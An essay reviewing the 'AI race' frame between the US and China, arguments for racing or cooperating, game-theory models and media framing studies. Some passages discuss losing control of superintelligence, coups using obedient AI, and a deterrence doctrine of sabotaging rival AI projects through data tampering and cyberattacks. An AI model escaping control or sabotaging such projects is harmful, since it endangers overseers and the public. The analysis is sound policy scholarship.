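# The AI race frame, international AI rules, and the argument that states must build AI to shape them

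## What the race frame says and how it could affect international rules

Politicians, officials and technology executives often describe the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a race between nations. They usually say that either the United States or China will win and gain a permanent economic and military advantage. This description, called the race frame, appears in national strategies, speeches and company advertising, and people often use it to argue against regulation. Critics say it describes the technology inaccurately and makes countries less willing to agree on rules.

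International AI governance consists of the treaties, declarations, technical standards, shared institutions and bilateral agreements that guide how states and firms develop and use AI. Binding rules, such as treaties, create legal duties for the states that ratify them. Most international AI texts so far are non-binding and create only political expectations, so a government that ignores a summit declaration may lose goodwill but breaks no law. Companies usually adopt technical standards by choice, but may find them hard to avoid once customers and regulators ask for them, which is one reason governments care who writes them.

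Countries that compete hard might refuse binding rules whatever words their leaders use, so the race frame may not be the cause of the shortage of such rules. To find out whether the words matter, researchers would have to separate their effect from that of the competition.

### Talking about a race and being in one

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) made an early distinction between the race narrative and an actual race, in which developers speed up or cut precautions because rivals might get there first. They assessed the risks of both, including corner-cutting on safety and governance and a higher chance of conflict. They also saw some basis for the narrative, since research groups were already competing for a small pool of skilled people and states such as China had announced that they meant to lead.

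A real AI race does harm by changing incentives, while race rhetoric does it by changing what people regard as reasonable. In a real race, a company that would like another three months of testing skips it because a competitor will not wait. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethics guidelines, briefly discusses the effect of rhetoric, drawing on *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. It warns that once research looks like a fierce contest, ethical considerations start to look like "impediments" to remove. According to the review, a race narrative alone would have much the same result as a real race, with fewer technical precautions and less dialogue between research groups.

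Many people are building AI very fast, but that does not show that speed is the best move for any of them, even a selfish one. A writer on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, compares the situation to a tournament where everyone earnestly but mistakenly plays chess when all the prizes go to the best checkers players. On this view, the mistake is harmful because people who assume that everyone must race also give up on persuading the others to slow down.

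People disagree about how far the United States and China are actually in a race. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage that calls the race for global dominance a fiction, at least in its origins. The passage says that almost nobody outside the West promotes the stronger versions of the story, and that the existing race is among mostly American companies. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work, but they think American conduct could provoke it into doing so. This more careful position is easier to defend, because China plainly competes in AI, and has said so in official documents, but that does not settle whether it is racing toward one particular kind of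 system.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also looked for other ways to describe the rush to build powerful AI that would encourage collaboration and responsible progress, and asked how researchers could help. In slides on the Future of Life Institute's website (2019), Ó hÉigeartaigh put more concrete options up for discussion, including a joint project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI able to do most mental work at least as well as skilled people, and a global agreement on sharing its benefits. He also wrote that "Beliefs matter", out of concern that a different kind of race might begin once AGI seemed close and its developers came to believe that only one of them could win.

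Later critics have not agreed on a replacement for the race frame. Verity Harding, who directs the AI & Geopolitics Project at Cambridge, recommends the space race as a model because diplomacy turned that rivalry into a framework of shared rules. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports her argument from a 2026 essay collection. *Against the new space race* considers the same comparison part of the problem because it makes technology look like a game with one winner and adds to the pressure on governments to regulate less. The White House used the comparison in its 2025 AI Action Plan to argue that America must win the AI race as it won the space race.

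History supports Harding in one respect. The Outer Space Treaty, which is binding, opened for signature in January 1967, during the space race and two and a half years before the Moon landing. It banned nuclear weapons in orbit and national claims to the Moon, but it didn't limit how fast anyone could get there. A race and binding rules can evidently coexist, at least when the rules don't restrict the race itself.

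### Where the frame came from

Much of the early material for the frame dates from 2017. On July 20 of that year, the State Council, China's cabinet, released a national AI plan. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the council calls AI "a new focus of international competition" and says it wants a first-mover advantage. The council aimed for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, reach a world-leading level in some technologies by 2025, and become the world's primary center of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan.

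The plan is less confrontational than those goals suggest. It acknowledges that China lagged in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. It promises work on AI safety and deeper cooperation on international laws, and calls for international AI organizations that would write standards jointly. It also encourages Chinese companies to lead in developing those standards. The text can therefore support a view of China as either a challenger or a negotiating partner.

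Six weeks later, on September 1, Russian president Vladimir Putin supplied the slogan for the race frame when he told students that whoever led in AI would become "the ruler of the world", as Meyer reported in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (2017). In a less famous part of the talk, he called it "strongly undesirable" for anyone to gain a monopoly and promised that Russia would share what it knew, according to AP's *Putin* (2017).

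American writers took up the theme quickly. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, opened *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) with Putin's remark, which he credited with moving AI from the laboratory to the forefront of international politics. He warned that the United States might take its military lead for granted, as the British navy had done with the aircraft carrier. Washington's general view of China was hardening at the same time. The US National Security Strategy of 2017 called China a "strategic competitor", a description that both parties then adopted. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviews 62 publications on the subject and traces the phrase "AI cold war" to an October 2018 article in *Wired*.

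He and Heeks distinguish "AI race" and "AI competition," which can refer to markets or science, from "arms race" and "cold war," which make AI a matter of national security. The latter terms present a foreign threat as grave enough to justify exceptional measures, which scholars call securitization. This matters for international rules because a government that regards a technology as a security matter will be slower to let outsiders inspect it.

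### The security dilemma

A security dilemma can draw two countries into an actual race that neither wanted. One state takes steps for its own safety, another feels less safe as a result and responds in kind, and both end up worse off. Suppose the United States builds military AI to guard against a Chinese attack. Chinese planners cannot tell from outside whether the systems are purely defensive, so they fund their own, and American officials then cite that spending as proof that they were right to begin. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to assess than missiles or aircraft were, because nobody can easily count it and the available tests of its abilities are imprecise.

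That sequence can occur without anyone using the word "race", but the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn’t Real* that the word does harm. When leaders announce that they are racing for dominance, they tell the other side how to interpret every new investment, and the metaphor "manufactures" the dilemma that it seems to describe. Arbel and Tokson propose this mechanism but do not have a case in which one government's change of language led another to change its spending. The effect would be hard to isolate, because governments rarely change their language and nothing else.

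Rendall and colleagues name three dangers of an actual race, beyond weak treaties: a rival might win, the race might trigger a war, and people might lose control of the AI. They think war could result partly from pressure to automate decisions about nuclear weapons and partly from fear that the balance of power is about to shift. A government that takes these dangers seriously has reasons to want rules even while it competes, so rivalry alone does not determine what states will agree to.

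### Two arguments for building AI

The leadership argument is that a great power must stay ahead in AI so that it, and not its rival, sets the rules. The AI Action Plan, which Arbel and Tokson quote, says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards". If that is right, a country that slows its AI development for the sake of good rules loses its chance to write them.

The participation argument extends this idea to any state, even a small one, by claiming that a country must take part in developing AI to have a say in global norms. The Council on Geostrategy's *AI power and British strategy* relies on a version of it, quoting Putin's line to support the claim that Britain must help the West to lead. Diane Coyle, an economist at Cambridge, objects in the 2026 essay collection that race talk harms middle powers (states other than the United States and China that have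 real economic or diplomatic weight) because it makes their interest in AI look like choosing a side. A more basic objection to both the participation and leadership arguments is that they recommend joining a competition whose existence they assume, along with the assumption that influence over rules goes to whoever competes best. An essay from the Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) points to hosting talks as another source of influence, and gives the example of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, whose weight in AI governance exceeds its technical strength.

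### Three explanations for weak rules

Treaties come slowly in most fields, so weak AI rules are not by themselves evidence that the race is a cause. If the race does contribute, it could do so in at least three ways.

According to the framing explanation, describing AI as a race changes what governments will accept. A minister who thinks of AI as a race sees any limit as a loss, even one that would bind the rival equally. In Harding's account, the only rule left is "don't slow down, and don't help anyone else speed up". Arbel and Tokson argue similarly that in domestic policy the frame makes deregulation look necessary when it is one choice among several. They think leaders who dropped the metaphor would again consider safety standards and agreements on military AI. This is the most hopeful of the explanations because a description is easier to change than a balance of power.

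The rivalry explanation is that states resist rules because they really are competing, and the frame merely describes that competition. Many realist scholars of international relations think the international system produces conflict between a rising power and an established one, whatever anybody calls it, although He and Heeks cite critics who find flaws in the historical cases behind that view. AI also gives states specific reasons for caution, because the same system can often serve civilian and military purposes. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian international affairs institute oiip, argues that the contest is genuine for the United States and China, while almost every other state can only choose whom to depend on. If the rivalry explanation is right, language is still worth watching as a sign of opinion, and *Mainframes*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, treats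 framing as such a "barometer". But *Mainframes* also supports the framing explanation, because it warns that the perception of an arms race could lead great powers to neglect safety.

The pretext explanation is that firms and officials who dislike rules for other reasons use the race as a respectable argument against them. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* opens with an advertisement that Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI data company Scale AI, placed in *The Washington Post* the day after attending Donald Trump's 2025 inauguration. The advertisement, addressed to the president, read "America Must Win the AI War". Arbel and Tokson describe the race as a convenient "alibi" for laboratories that give safety a low priority. In the academic literature, He and Heeks found some authors who wonder whether talk of an AI cold war is partly meant to disrupt new regulation,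 and some who think that many of the people using such language believe it. People who stand to gain from a claim may still believe it, and the threat they describe may be real.

The three can reinforce one another. A company might promote the race for commercial reasons, officials might come to believe in it, and China might then respond to what those officials do. Three kinds of evidence help show which of the three mattered most in a given case where a government refused or weakened a rule.

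| Evidence | Framing explanation | Rivalry explanation | Pretext explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Governments turn against rules after their leaders adopt the frame, without a matching change in the rival's strength | Positions move after real events, such as a rival's breakthrough, whatever the language | The same people opposed such rules before they ever mentioned a race |
| Forums with the same members | States agree to more where talks center on shared dangers than where they center on winning | States refuse whatever would cost them an advantage, in every forum | Opposition follows the cost to particular firms or agencies |
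| Stated reasons and conduct | Leaders act on the frame even when doing so is expensive | Private statements and spending match the public worry about the rival | Officials cite the rival against rules that would not affect the race, and forget it when trade with the rival pays |

Timing is the weakest of these. The Chinese plan, Putin's remark and the new American strategy all appeared within about five months of one another, so it is unclear from the frame's origins whether the language or the rivalry came first. Later episodes are better evidence, especially those in which one country changes government while its rival stays much the same.

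Comparing forums works well because it holds the rivalry roughly constant. If the United States and China sign one text and one of them rejects another a few months later, their general relations cannot be the whole reason. But forums differ in more than their language. A non-binding declaration about safety research commits a government to much less than a treaty on weapons does, so a fair comparison needs texts with similar legal force and burdens.

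Private statements, when available, are the best evidence of sincerity. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen of Axios, who recalled that President Biden's senior officials were "unusually blunt" in background conversations that they calculated every move on AI to keep China from getting ahead. That counts against the pretext explanation, at least for those officials. But a sincere belief in the race evidently left room for some regulation, because the same administration ordered AI companies to report basic safety information. Trump, who faced the same rival, rescinded the order as one of his first acts in office.

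Without private statements, the best test of whether a government truly fears falling behind is how it responds to an offer of limits that both sides could verify. A government with that fear should at least be interested, because its rival would have to slow down too. If it rejects the offer without examining it, either it can no longer imagine any outcome except winning, or it had other reasons for opposing limits all along.

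## The argument that a leading power must win in order to write the rules

An official version of the leadership argument appeared in March 2021 in the final report of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Congress created the commission, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. The commissioners urged the government to win the technology competition with China and to form a coalition of democracies that would promote shared norms for AI. They also opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, partly because they doubted that Russia and China would obey one.

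The commissioners were mostly thinking of a technology that would gradually strengthen whole economies and armies. By 2024, the best-known advocates of American leadership were writing about superintelligence. A country that fell behind a rival with superintelligence might never get the chance to catch up or compensate with other strengths, as it could with an ordinary technology.

### From a technical lead to rules for everyone

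*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) identifies four assumptions behind the case for racing. The first is that AGI is feasible soon. The second is that whoever alone controls it gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. The third is that a country's safety and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage, and the fourth is that at least one rival is racing for it or probably will. None of these assumptions concerns rules, so the leadership argument must also claim that no treaty can restrain rivals while the race is close, and that a country far enough ahead can impose good rules on the rest.

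Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, defended the whole chain of argument in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his book-length essay *Situational Awareness*. He used the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technical lead can do. A US-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed one of the world's largest armies in 100 hours of ground fighting, losing 292 people while Iraq lost tens of thousands. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligent AI to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so he argued that a country one to three years ahead would have a comparable advantage and might even be able to destroy its rival's nuclear weapons before they could be launched.

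Aschenbrenner feared that a dictatorship that won the AI race could last indefinitely. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police, who sometimes refuse orders or join a coup. He argued that robots and AI systems that obey one person would remove that check. He added that he believes in democracy because he does not know what the right values are, and democracy leaves room to correct mistakes.

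He called the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful". He reasoned that a government that understood superintelligence well enough to fear it would also see that a few months' delay could leave it permanently behind, and that each side would expect the other to break out of the agreement. He wanted the United States to "use that lead to enforce safety norms on the rest of the world". He argued that a two-year lead would let American developers stop for six months at a dangerous moment to make their systems safer, while a two-month lead would be too short for that.

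Aschenbrenner cites nuclear weapons as a precedent. The United States offered other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology if they accepted limits on the bomb, and backed the arrangement with its military power. But this history supports his argument less than he suggests, because the United States got agreed rules only after it faced a near-equal rival. In 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs, it proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union refused. The Nonproliferation Treaty came in 1968, when both countries had large arsenals, and they drafted much of it together. Aschenbrenner could reply that superintelligence would give a country far more power than a few early bombs did. That may be true, but he would then be describing something closer to conquest than to the nonproliferation bargain.

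Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a more cooperative version in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Under this "entente" strategy, a coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, limit its adversaries' access to them, and use AI to gain "robust military superiority". It would also share the benefits of AI with a growing group of countries that supported its aims. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the democracies' strong position at the end of the Cold War. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that such phrases give Russia and China good reason to fear for their security. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, called the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to America's security interests. Amodei has since put more weight on how the coalition should behave. According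 to The Decoder, a technology news site, he asked democracies in a January 2026 essay to use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

Whether a lead produces good rules depends on politics, and the political record since 2024 is not encouraging. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checked the dated forecasts in *Situational Awareness* and found them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. The response has included commercial deals and looser export controls, which Aschenbrenner had not expected from a government protecting its lead.

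### Deterrence instead of victory

Alexandr Wang told Trump in a newspaper advertisement that America must win the AI war. About two months later, he published a strategy that rejected a bid for AI dominance, written with Schmidt and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) considers what would happen if the United States gathered its best researchers in a desert compound to build superintelligence. Satellites would spot the compound, and a large share of the researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. China would have reason to stop the project because it would be in danger whether the Americans succeeded or lost control of what they had built.

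Hendrycks and his co-authors expect a government in that position to resort to sabotage. The government could start by spying, then have insiders tamper with training data, then launch cyberattacks on a data center's cooling or power supply, and as a last resort fire missiles. Buried data centers would take three to five times as long to build and would still be open to hackers and insiders. Hendrycks and his co-authors think a standoff already exists because every major power can do this to every other. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

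They agree with Aschenbrenner that a voluntary halt would fail, because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid and a treaty without verification would be "toothless". They also want the United States to make its own advanced chips and keep the West at the forefront. But they do not accept that one country can win and then dictate terms. They recommend narrower understandings between rivals, such as a shared view of which attacks count as escalation and an agreement not to fortify data centers. Their model is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defenses so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. On this account, a country gets a say in the rules because it can wreck a rival's AI project, whether or not it leads in AI.

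The standoff may not last. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that algorithms and chips will keep improving even if sabotage disables a large data center, so developers will eventually be able to do the same work with less equipment. If cyber defenses also improve, missiles may become the only threat left, and a mistaken belief about what is happening in one building could start a war. They leave open whether the strategy is worth trying.

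### A model of teams that cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a mathematical version of the claim that close races are dangerous. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winning team's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

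A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 it does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All the teams choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning in a rival's place is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it also adds an *ε* chance of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*.

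More teams or more enmity therefore means less safety. A higher *µ* means more safety, because skill then decides the race and a team gains little by cutting corners. The model has two further cases, in which teams know only their own capability or know everyone's. With *µ* = 1, its formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
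|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every column. The risk can fall, however, when skill matters much more than risk-taking and teams know only their own capability. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and they rarely win in a larger field. With *µ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, for instance, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Outside that case, a country that starts building frontier AI to gain a voice in the rules may add to the danger it wants the rules to reduce.

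More surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. A leader that can see a rival close behind has a reason to hurry, and so does a team that knows it is weak. This complicates arms control, since inspectors who confirm that a rival is obeying a limit may also reveal how near it is to catching up. But Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy also makes it harder for teams to trust one another enough to reach an agreement.

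Political language could plausibly change enmity, but it has little effect on the model's other quantities. The technology largely determines *µ*, and money and skill limit the number of teams. Armstrong and his co-authors suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. A leader who tells the public that a rival's success would be a calamity tends to raise enmity, at least if people believe it. Enmity exceeds 1 when a team would prefer disaster to its rival's victory. The model leaves that case out, but Hendrycks and colleagues take it seriously and compare it to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". People can also have solid reasons for enmity that don't come from rhetoric, such as expecting to live under the winner's secret police. The model can be used to work out what would follow if the race frame raised enmity, but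 not whether it does.

The same equations partly support Aschenbrenner's argument. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the front-runner's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity (*e*), up to a maximum of 1, so a bigger lead makes it more cautious. But halving enmity raises the leader's safety level as much as doubling its lead does, and unlike being ahead, reducing enmity is something both sides can work on at once.

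### Two states deciding whether to race

Much of the dispute is about which of two games the United States and China are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. In a stag hunt, also called a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does, and races only if it fears the other will. The name comes from hunters who can catch a stag together but are tempted to leave and chase a hare alone.

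Suppose that each state gets 3 if both hold back. A state that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0, and if both race each gets 2. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use these numbers to represent the view of people who favor racing, and they make a prisoner's dilemma. Now add the possibility of a catastrophe that leaves both states with −10 instead. One racing state causes it with probability *p*, and two racing states with probability 2*p*, since either hurried project could go wrong. The expected payoffs for each state are then:

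| *p* | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5% | 3 | 3.3 | −0.5 | 0.8 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 10% | 3 | 2.6 | −1 | −0.4 | Stag hunt |
| 20% | 3 | 1.2 | −2 | −2.8 | Holding back is always better |

If the rival holds back, holding back is worth 3 and racing is worth 4 − 14*p*, so holding back is the better choice once *p* passes 1/14, or about 7%. If the rival races, holding back is worth −10*p* and racing is worth 2 − 24*p*, so holding back is better once *p* passes 1/7, or about 14%. Between these thresholds, the better choice depends on how confident a state is that its rival will hold back. The confidence it needs to hold back falls as the danger rises, from 60% at *p* = 10% to 32% at *p* = 12%.

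These thresholds depend on how bad a government thinks domination by its rival would be. If it considers domination as bad as the catastrophe, so that both count as 0, the thresholds rise to 25% and 50%. If a second racing state adds no danger beyond that created by the first, restraint is never the best reply to a rival that races, however high the risk. This case is the hardest for critics of racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its opponent will race. They consider such certainty unrealistic, partly because a state's own restraint makes its opponent less likely to race.

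Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's paper also shows, perhaps unintentionally, why warning that a race would be terrible is not enough. When they lower the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1, the game stays a prisoner's dilemma. It becomes a stag hunt only after they also lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 and raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5. So persuading a government to hold back means convincing it that winning alone would be worse than an agreement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of the payoffs matters, but their opponents dispute that order.

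In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) assume a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers, and ask how bad a catastrophe must be before a state prefers to pause. They model a winner-takes-all contest between two equally capable states that are both fairly sure how it would go. By the paper's formulas, each state should match the other's pause if the harm from a catastrophe would be more than about 1.6 times the value of a safe victory. For a state to pause while its rival keeps racing, the harm would have to be about 8.9 times that value. When the model's measure of uncertainty is doubled, meaning the states are less sure that anyone can build superintelligence, the two figures fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

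If the leading state has a 90% chance of winning when both sides follow the same policy, it prefers to pause, whatever its rival does, once a catastrophe would be about as bad as a safe victory would be good. The trailing state keeps racing until a catastrophe would be about 3.7 times as bad as a safe victory would be good, because cutting corners is its only chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion". In this model, Aschenbrenner was right that a comfortable lead lets a country be careful, but that lead also gives the country behind the strongest reason to reject the leader's rules.

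Governments act on the risk they perceive. Two officials can agree about everything else, but if one puts *p* at 2% and the other at 10%, the first sees a prisoner's dilemma and the second a stag hunt. Roussel and colleagues argue that perceived danger has been rising since 2023, and cite expert statements, polls and the institutions governments have set up to test AI for safety. The polling evidence is fairly strong. In one survey, 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence before it is demonstrably safe. The evidence about governments is weaker, because it includes the order on safety reporting that Biden signed in 2023 and Trump later revoked.

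### Objections from the argument's own premises

Katzke and Futerman assume, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments act rationally to survive. They argue that racing is reckless under these assumptions, because a nuclear-armed rival would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. The racing state could feel safe from attack only if its rival did not grasp the stakes, could not see the project, or expected to win. But a rival that did not grasp the stakes would not be racing, so there would be no need to beat it. A project that needs enormous data centers is unlikely to stay hidden. And a rival that expects to win must be close behind, which leaves the leader no time for safety.

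If the same assumption holds, the AI is also harder to control. Rivals could match gradual progress, so a decisive advantage requires AI to improve very abruptly, which leaves engineers little time to check whether their safeguards still work. Katzke and Futerman also worry that whoever ran an American superintelligence, whether a company or a government agency, would be as far ahead of other Americans as of China and could use that advantage to stage a coup.

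Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the advantage would be decisive. A country might need to be fifteen steps ahead to dominate another, and a lead of one or two steps might achieve little. Large leads are also hard to keep when rivals can steal a finished model. In 2025, observers generally placed AI companies at level two or three on a five-level cybersecurity scale, on which only level five would stop the best-resourced state spies. Racing would also hurt the safety research that is supposed to make racing acceptable. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one replaces it.

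These criticisms are in tension, because a rival has less reason to bomb a project whose success would not be decisive. But either one is a problem for the leadership argument. If superintelligence would give its owner total dominance, rivals will act before it is built, and if it would not, the winner cannot simply impose its rules.

Rendall and colleagues directly criticize Aschenbrenner's final step. To write the rules as he proposes, the United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war. It would then have to frighten Beijing into accepting a safety regime, or else disarm and overthrow the Chinese government without unbearable losses. It would also have to want such a regime, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a race would lead to preventive war, because officials may dismiss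 superintelligence as science fiction and because it is hard to imagine a nuclear power attacking another over apparently harmless computing. But they think leaders might risk an attack if an explosion in AI capability were clearly under way.

This literature is less independent than the number of papers suggests. Leonard Dung co-wrote three of the papers: the 2025 paper with Hellrigel-Holderbaum, the 2026 model of a pause, and the "triple risk" paper with Rendall. Two of the 2026 model's authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Agreement among these papers is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected researchers would be, though these ties don't make the reasoning wrong.

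### An authoritarian winner, cheating and verification

The best reply to the critics is that the wrong side might win and impose a permanent global dictatorship. Someone who thinks this would be about as bad as extinction can reasonably run some risk of extinction to prevent it. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, American officials see a 10% chance of losing control of an American superintelligence. They also see a 20% chance that China will build one if they hold back, and they dread that outcome equally whether or not China keeps control of the system. Racing is then rational for them, even though it endangers everybody.

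Katzke and Futerman respond that the 20% is not fixed. An agreement that brought it below 10% would reverse the decision, and China has the same incentive to accept one if it also fears losing control. Their warning about a coup at home also weakens the case for racing, since an American victory might not preserve democracy. But an American and a Chinese victory would still not be equally dangerous, because a country with elections, courts and a free press has at least some chance of restraining whoever controls the system, and a one-party state has much less. Defenders of American leadership can therefore admit the danger of a domestic dictator and still prefer an American victory.

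The critics are most optimistic about an agreement's ability to survive cheating. Katzke and Futerman argue that checks need not be perfect, because in a stag hunt neither side wants to cheat unless it thinks the other is cheating. They cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control mostly fails when inspections thorough enough to prove compliance would also reveal military secrets. This problem looks severe for AI in general, because civilian and military systems are nearly indistinguishable and both are widely used. They think a superintelligence project should be easier to check, because it would need the very largest data centers, which satellites can see, and the economy would not yet depend on it.

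There are two good reasons to doubt this. The companies pursuing superintelligence also sell AI to the public, so a forbidden project could look to inspectors much like work on next year's product. The need for giant data centers may also be temporary. Katzke and Futerman concede that more efficient algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make violations harder to spot, and Rendall and his co-authors expect that people will eventually be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Aschenbrenner's fear of a sudden breakout matters most at that stage, because if a few months of secret work could settle the contest, inspectors might discover it too late. A treaty that relies on counting data centers could still give researchers years to work on safety and better methods of inspection, but it would need replacing before superintelligence could be built without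 such large sites.

Countries can cooperate in some ways without being able to catch cheats. Rendall and colleagues point out that no country benefits when its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a selfish reason to share what it learns about controlling AI. During the Cold War, the United States similarly shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

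## What studies of race language have measured

Researchers have looked for evidence that the race frame is common, that it changes opinions, and that it changes rules. Each claim needs its own evidence, since a phrase could appear often in newspapers without persuading readers, or persuade the public without affecting international agreements.

### How common the frame is

For *Mainframes* (2020), CSET searched more than 4,000 English-language articles published from 2012 to 2019 by the news agency Reuters, the military news site *Defense One* and the journal *Foreign Affairs*. It counted articles with a "competition frame", which is broader than the race frame because it includes contests between companies. Phrases that qualified included "arms race", "Sputnik moment" and "battle for talent". The number of articles with the frame grew over the period, but their share of all AI articles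 peaked in 2015, two years before China's national plan and Putin's remark about ruling the world. Most of these articles used the frame to explain events. In the United States, the people who most often used it to call for change came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department.

The follow-up study *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021) gives a better idea of the frame's overall share. It searched 7.9 million articles from 325 US news sources and found 125,567 that mentioned AI between 2012 and 2020. The competition frame occurred 1,702 times. In 2020 it appeared in 1.3% of AI articles, about as often as the killer robots, mass unemployment and economic gold rush storylines combined. More than 95% of AI articles, many of them routine financial news, used none of these four frames.

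The 1.3% figure is rough. The search counted the frame only when a term such as "arms race" or "rivalry" came within 20 characters of a mention of AI, so it would miss an article that named AI in one sentence and described a contest with China in the next. It also picked up ordinary business rivalry. Three distributors of company press releases (PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire) supplied 509 of the 1,702 occurrences, or 30%. The data end in 2020, before ChatGPT made AI a common topic of conversation. The data support the claim that competition was the most common of the big stories about AI, but not that it dominated the coverage.

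Counts like these show little about how the articles portray China. *Yellow Techno-Peril* (McInerney, 2024) analyzes the language of American coverage collected through daily news alerts in 2022 and 2023. McInerney argues that the coverage often presents the United States and China as opposed civilizations, which makes cooperation between them look impossible. One commentator attributed China's advantage in AI to Confucius and the "docility" of Chinese citizens. A US Air Force general suggested that American military AI would be more ethical because the country is a "Judeo-Christian society". McInerney also sees similarities to the "Yellow Peril", an old Western fear of being overrun by Asia, and to American alarm about Japanese carmakers in the 1980s.

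If McInerney is right, the race frame portrays the other contestant as untrustworthy by nature, and anyone who believes that has little reason to negotiate. But McInerney searched for news about the "AI arms race" and selected articles by hand, so the study can't show how common this portrayal is in AI coverage or whether readers absorb it. Hostile portrayals of China were also spreading outside technology news. *Enemies Abroad, Animosity at Home*, a study of television transcripts from 2010 to 2020, found that both CNN and Fox News increasingly portrayed China as a threat, so people writing about AI may have repeated existing hostility as much as they added to it.

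### The language of the G20

Turobov (2025), in *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, analyzed 71 official documents of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States, China and Russia, from China's presidency in 2016 to Brazil's in 2024. Turobov reports that the language of competition, race and rivalry never appears where the documents discuss AI governance, and concludes that the G20 has deliberately kept the subject separate from its members' other disputes.

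The article does not explain how Turobov decided which passages counted as AI governance. The choice matters because the documents acknowledge economic and security tensions in other passages. A bigger problem is that G20 members adopt their texts by consensus. Neither the United States nor China would accept a sentence about the need to beat it, so a count of zero is likely whether the race frame is powerful or harmless.

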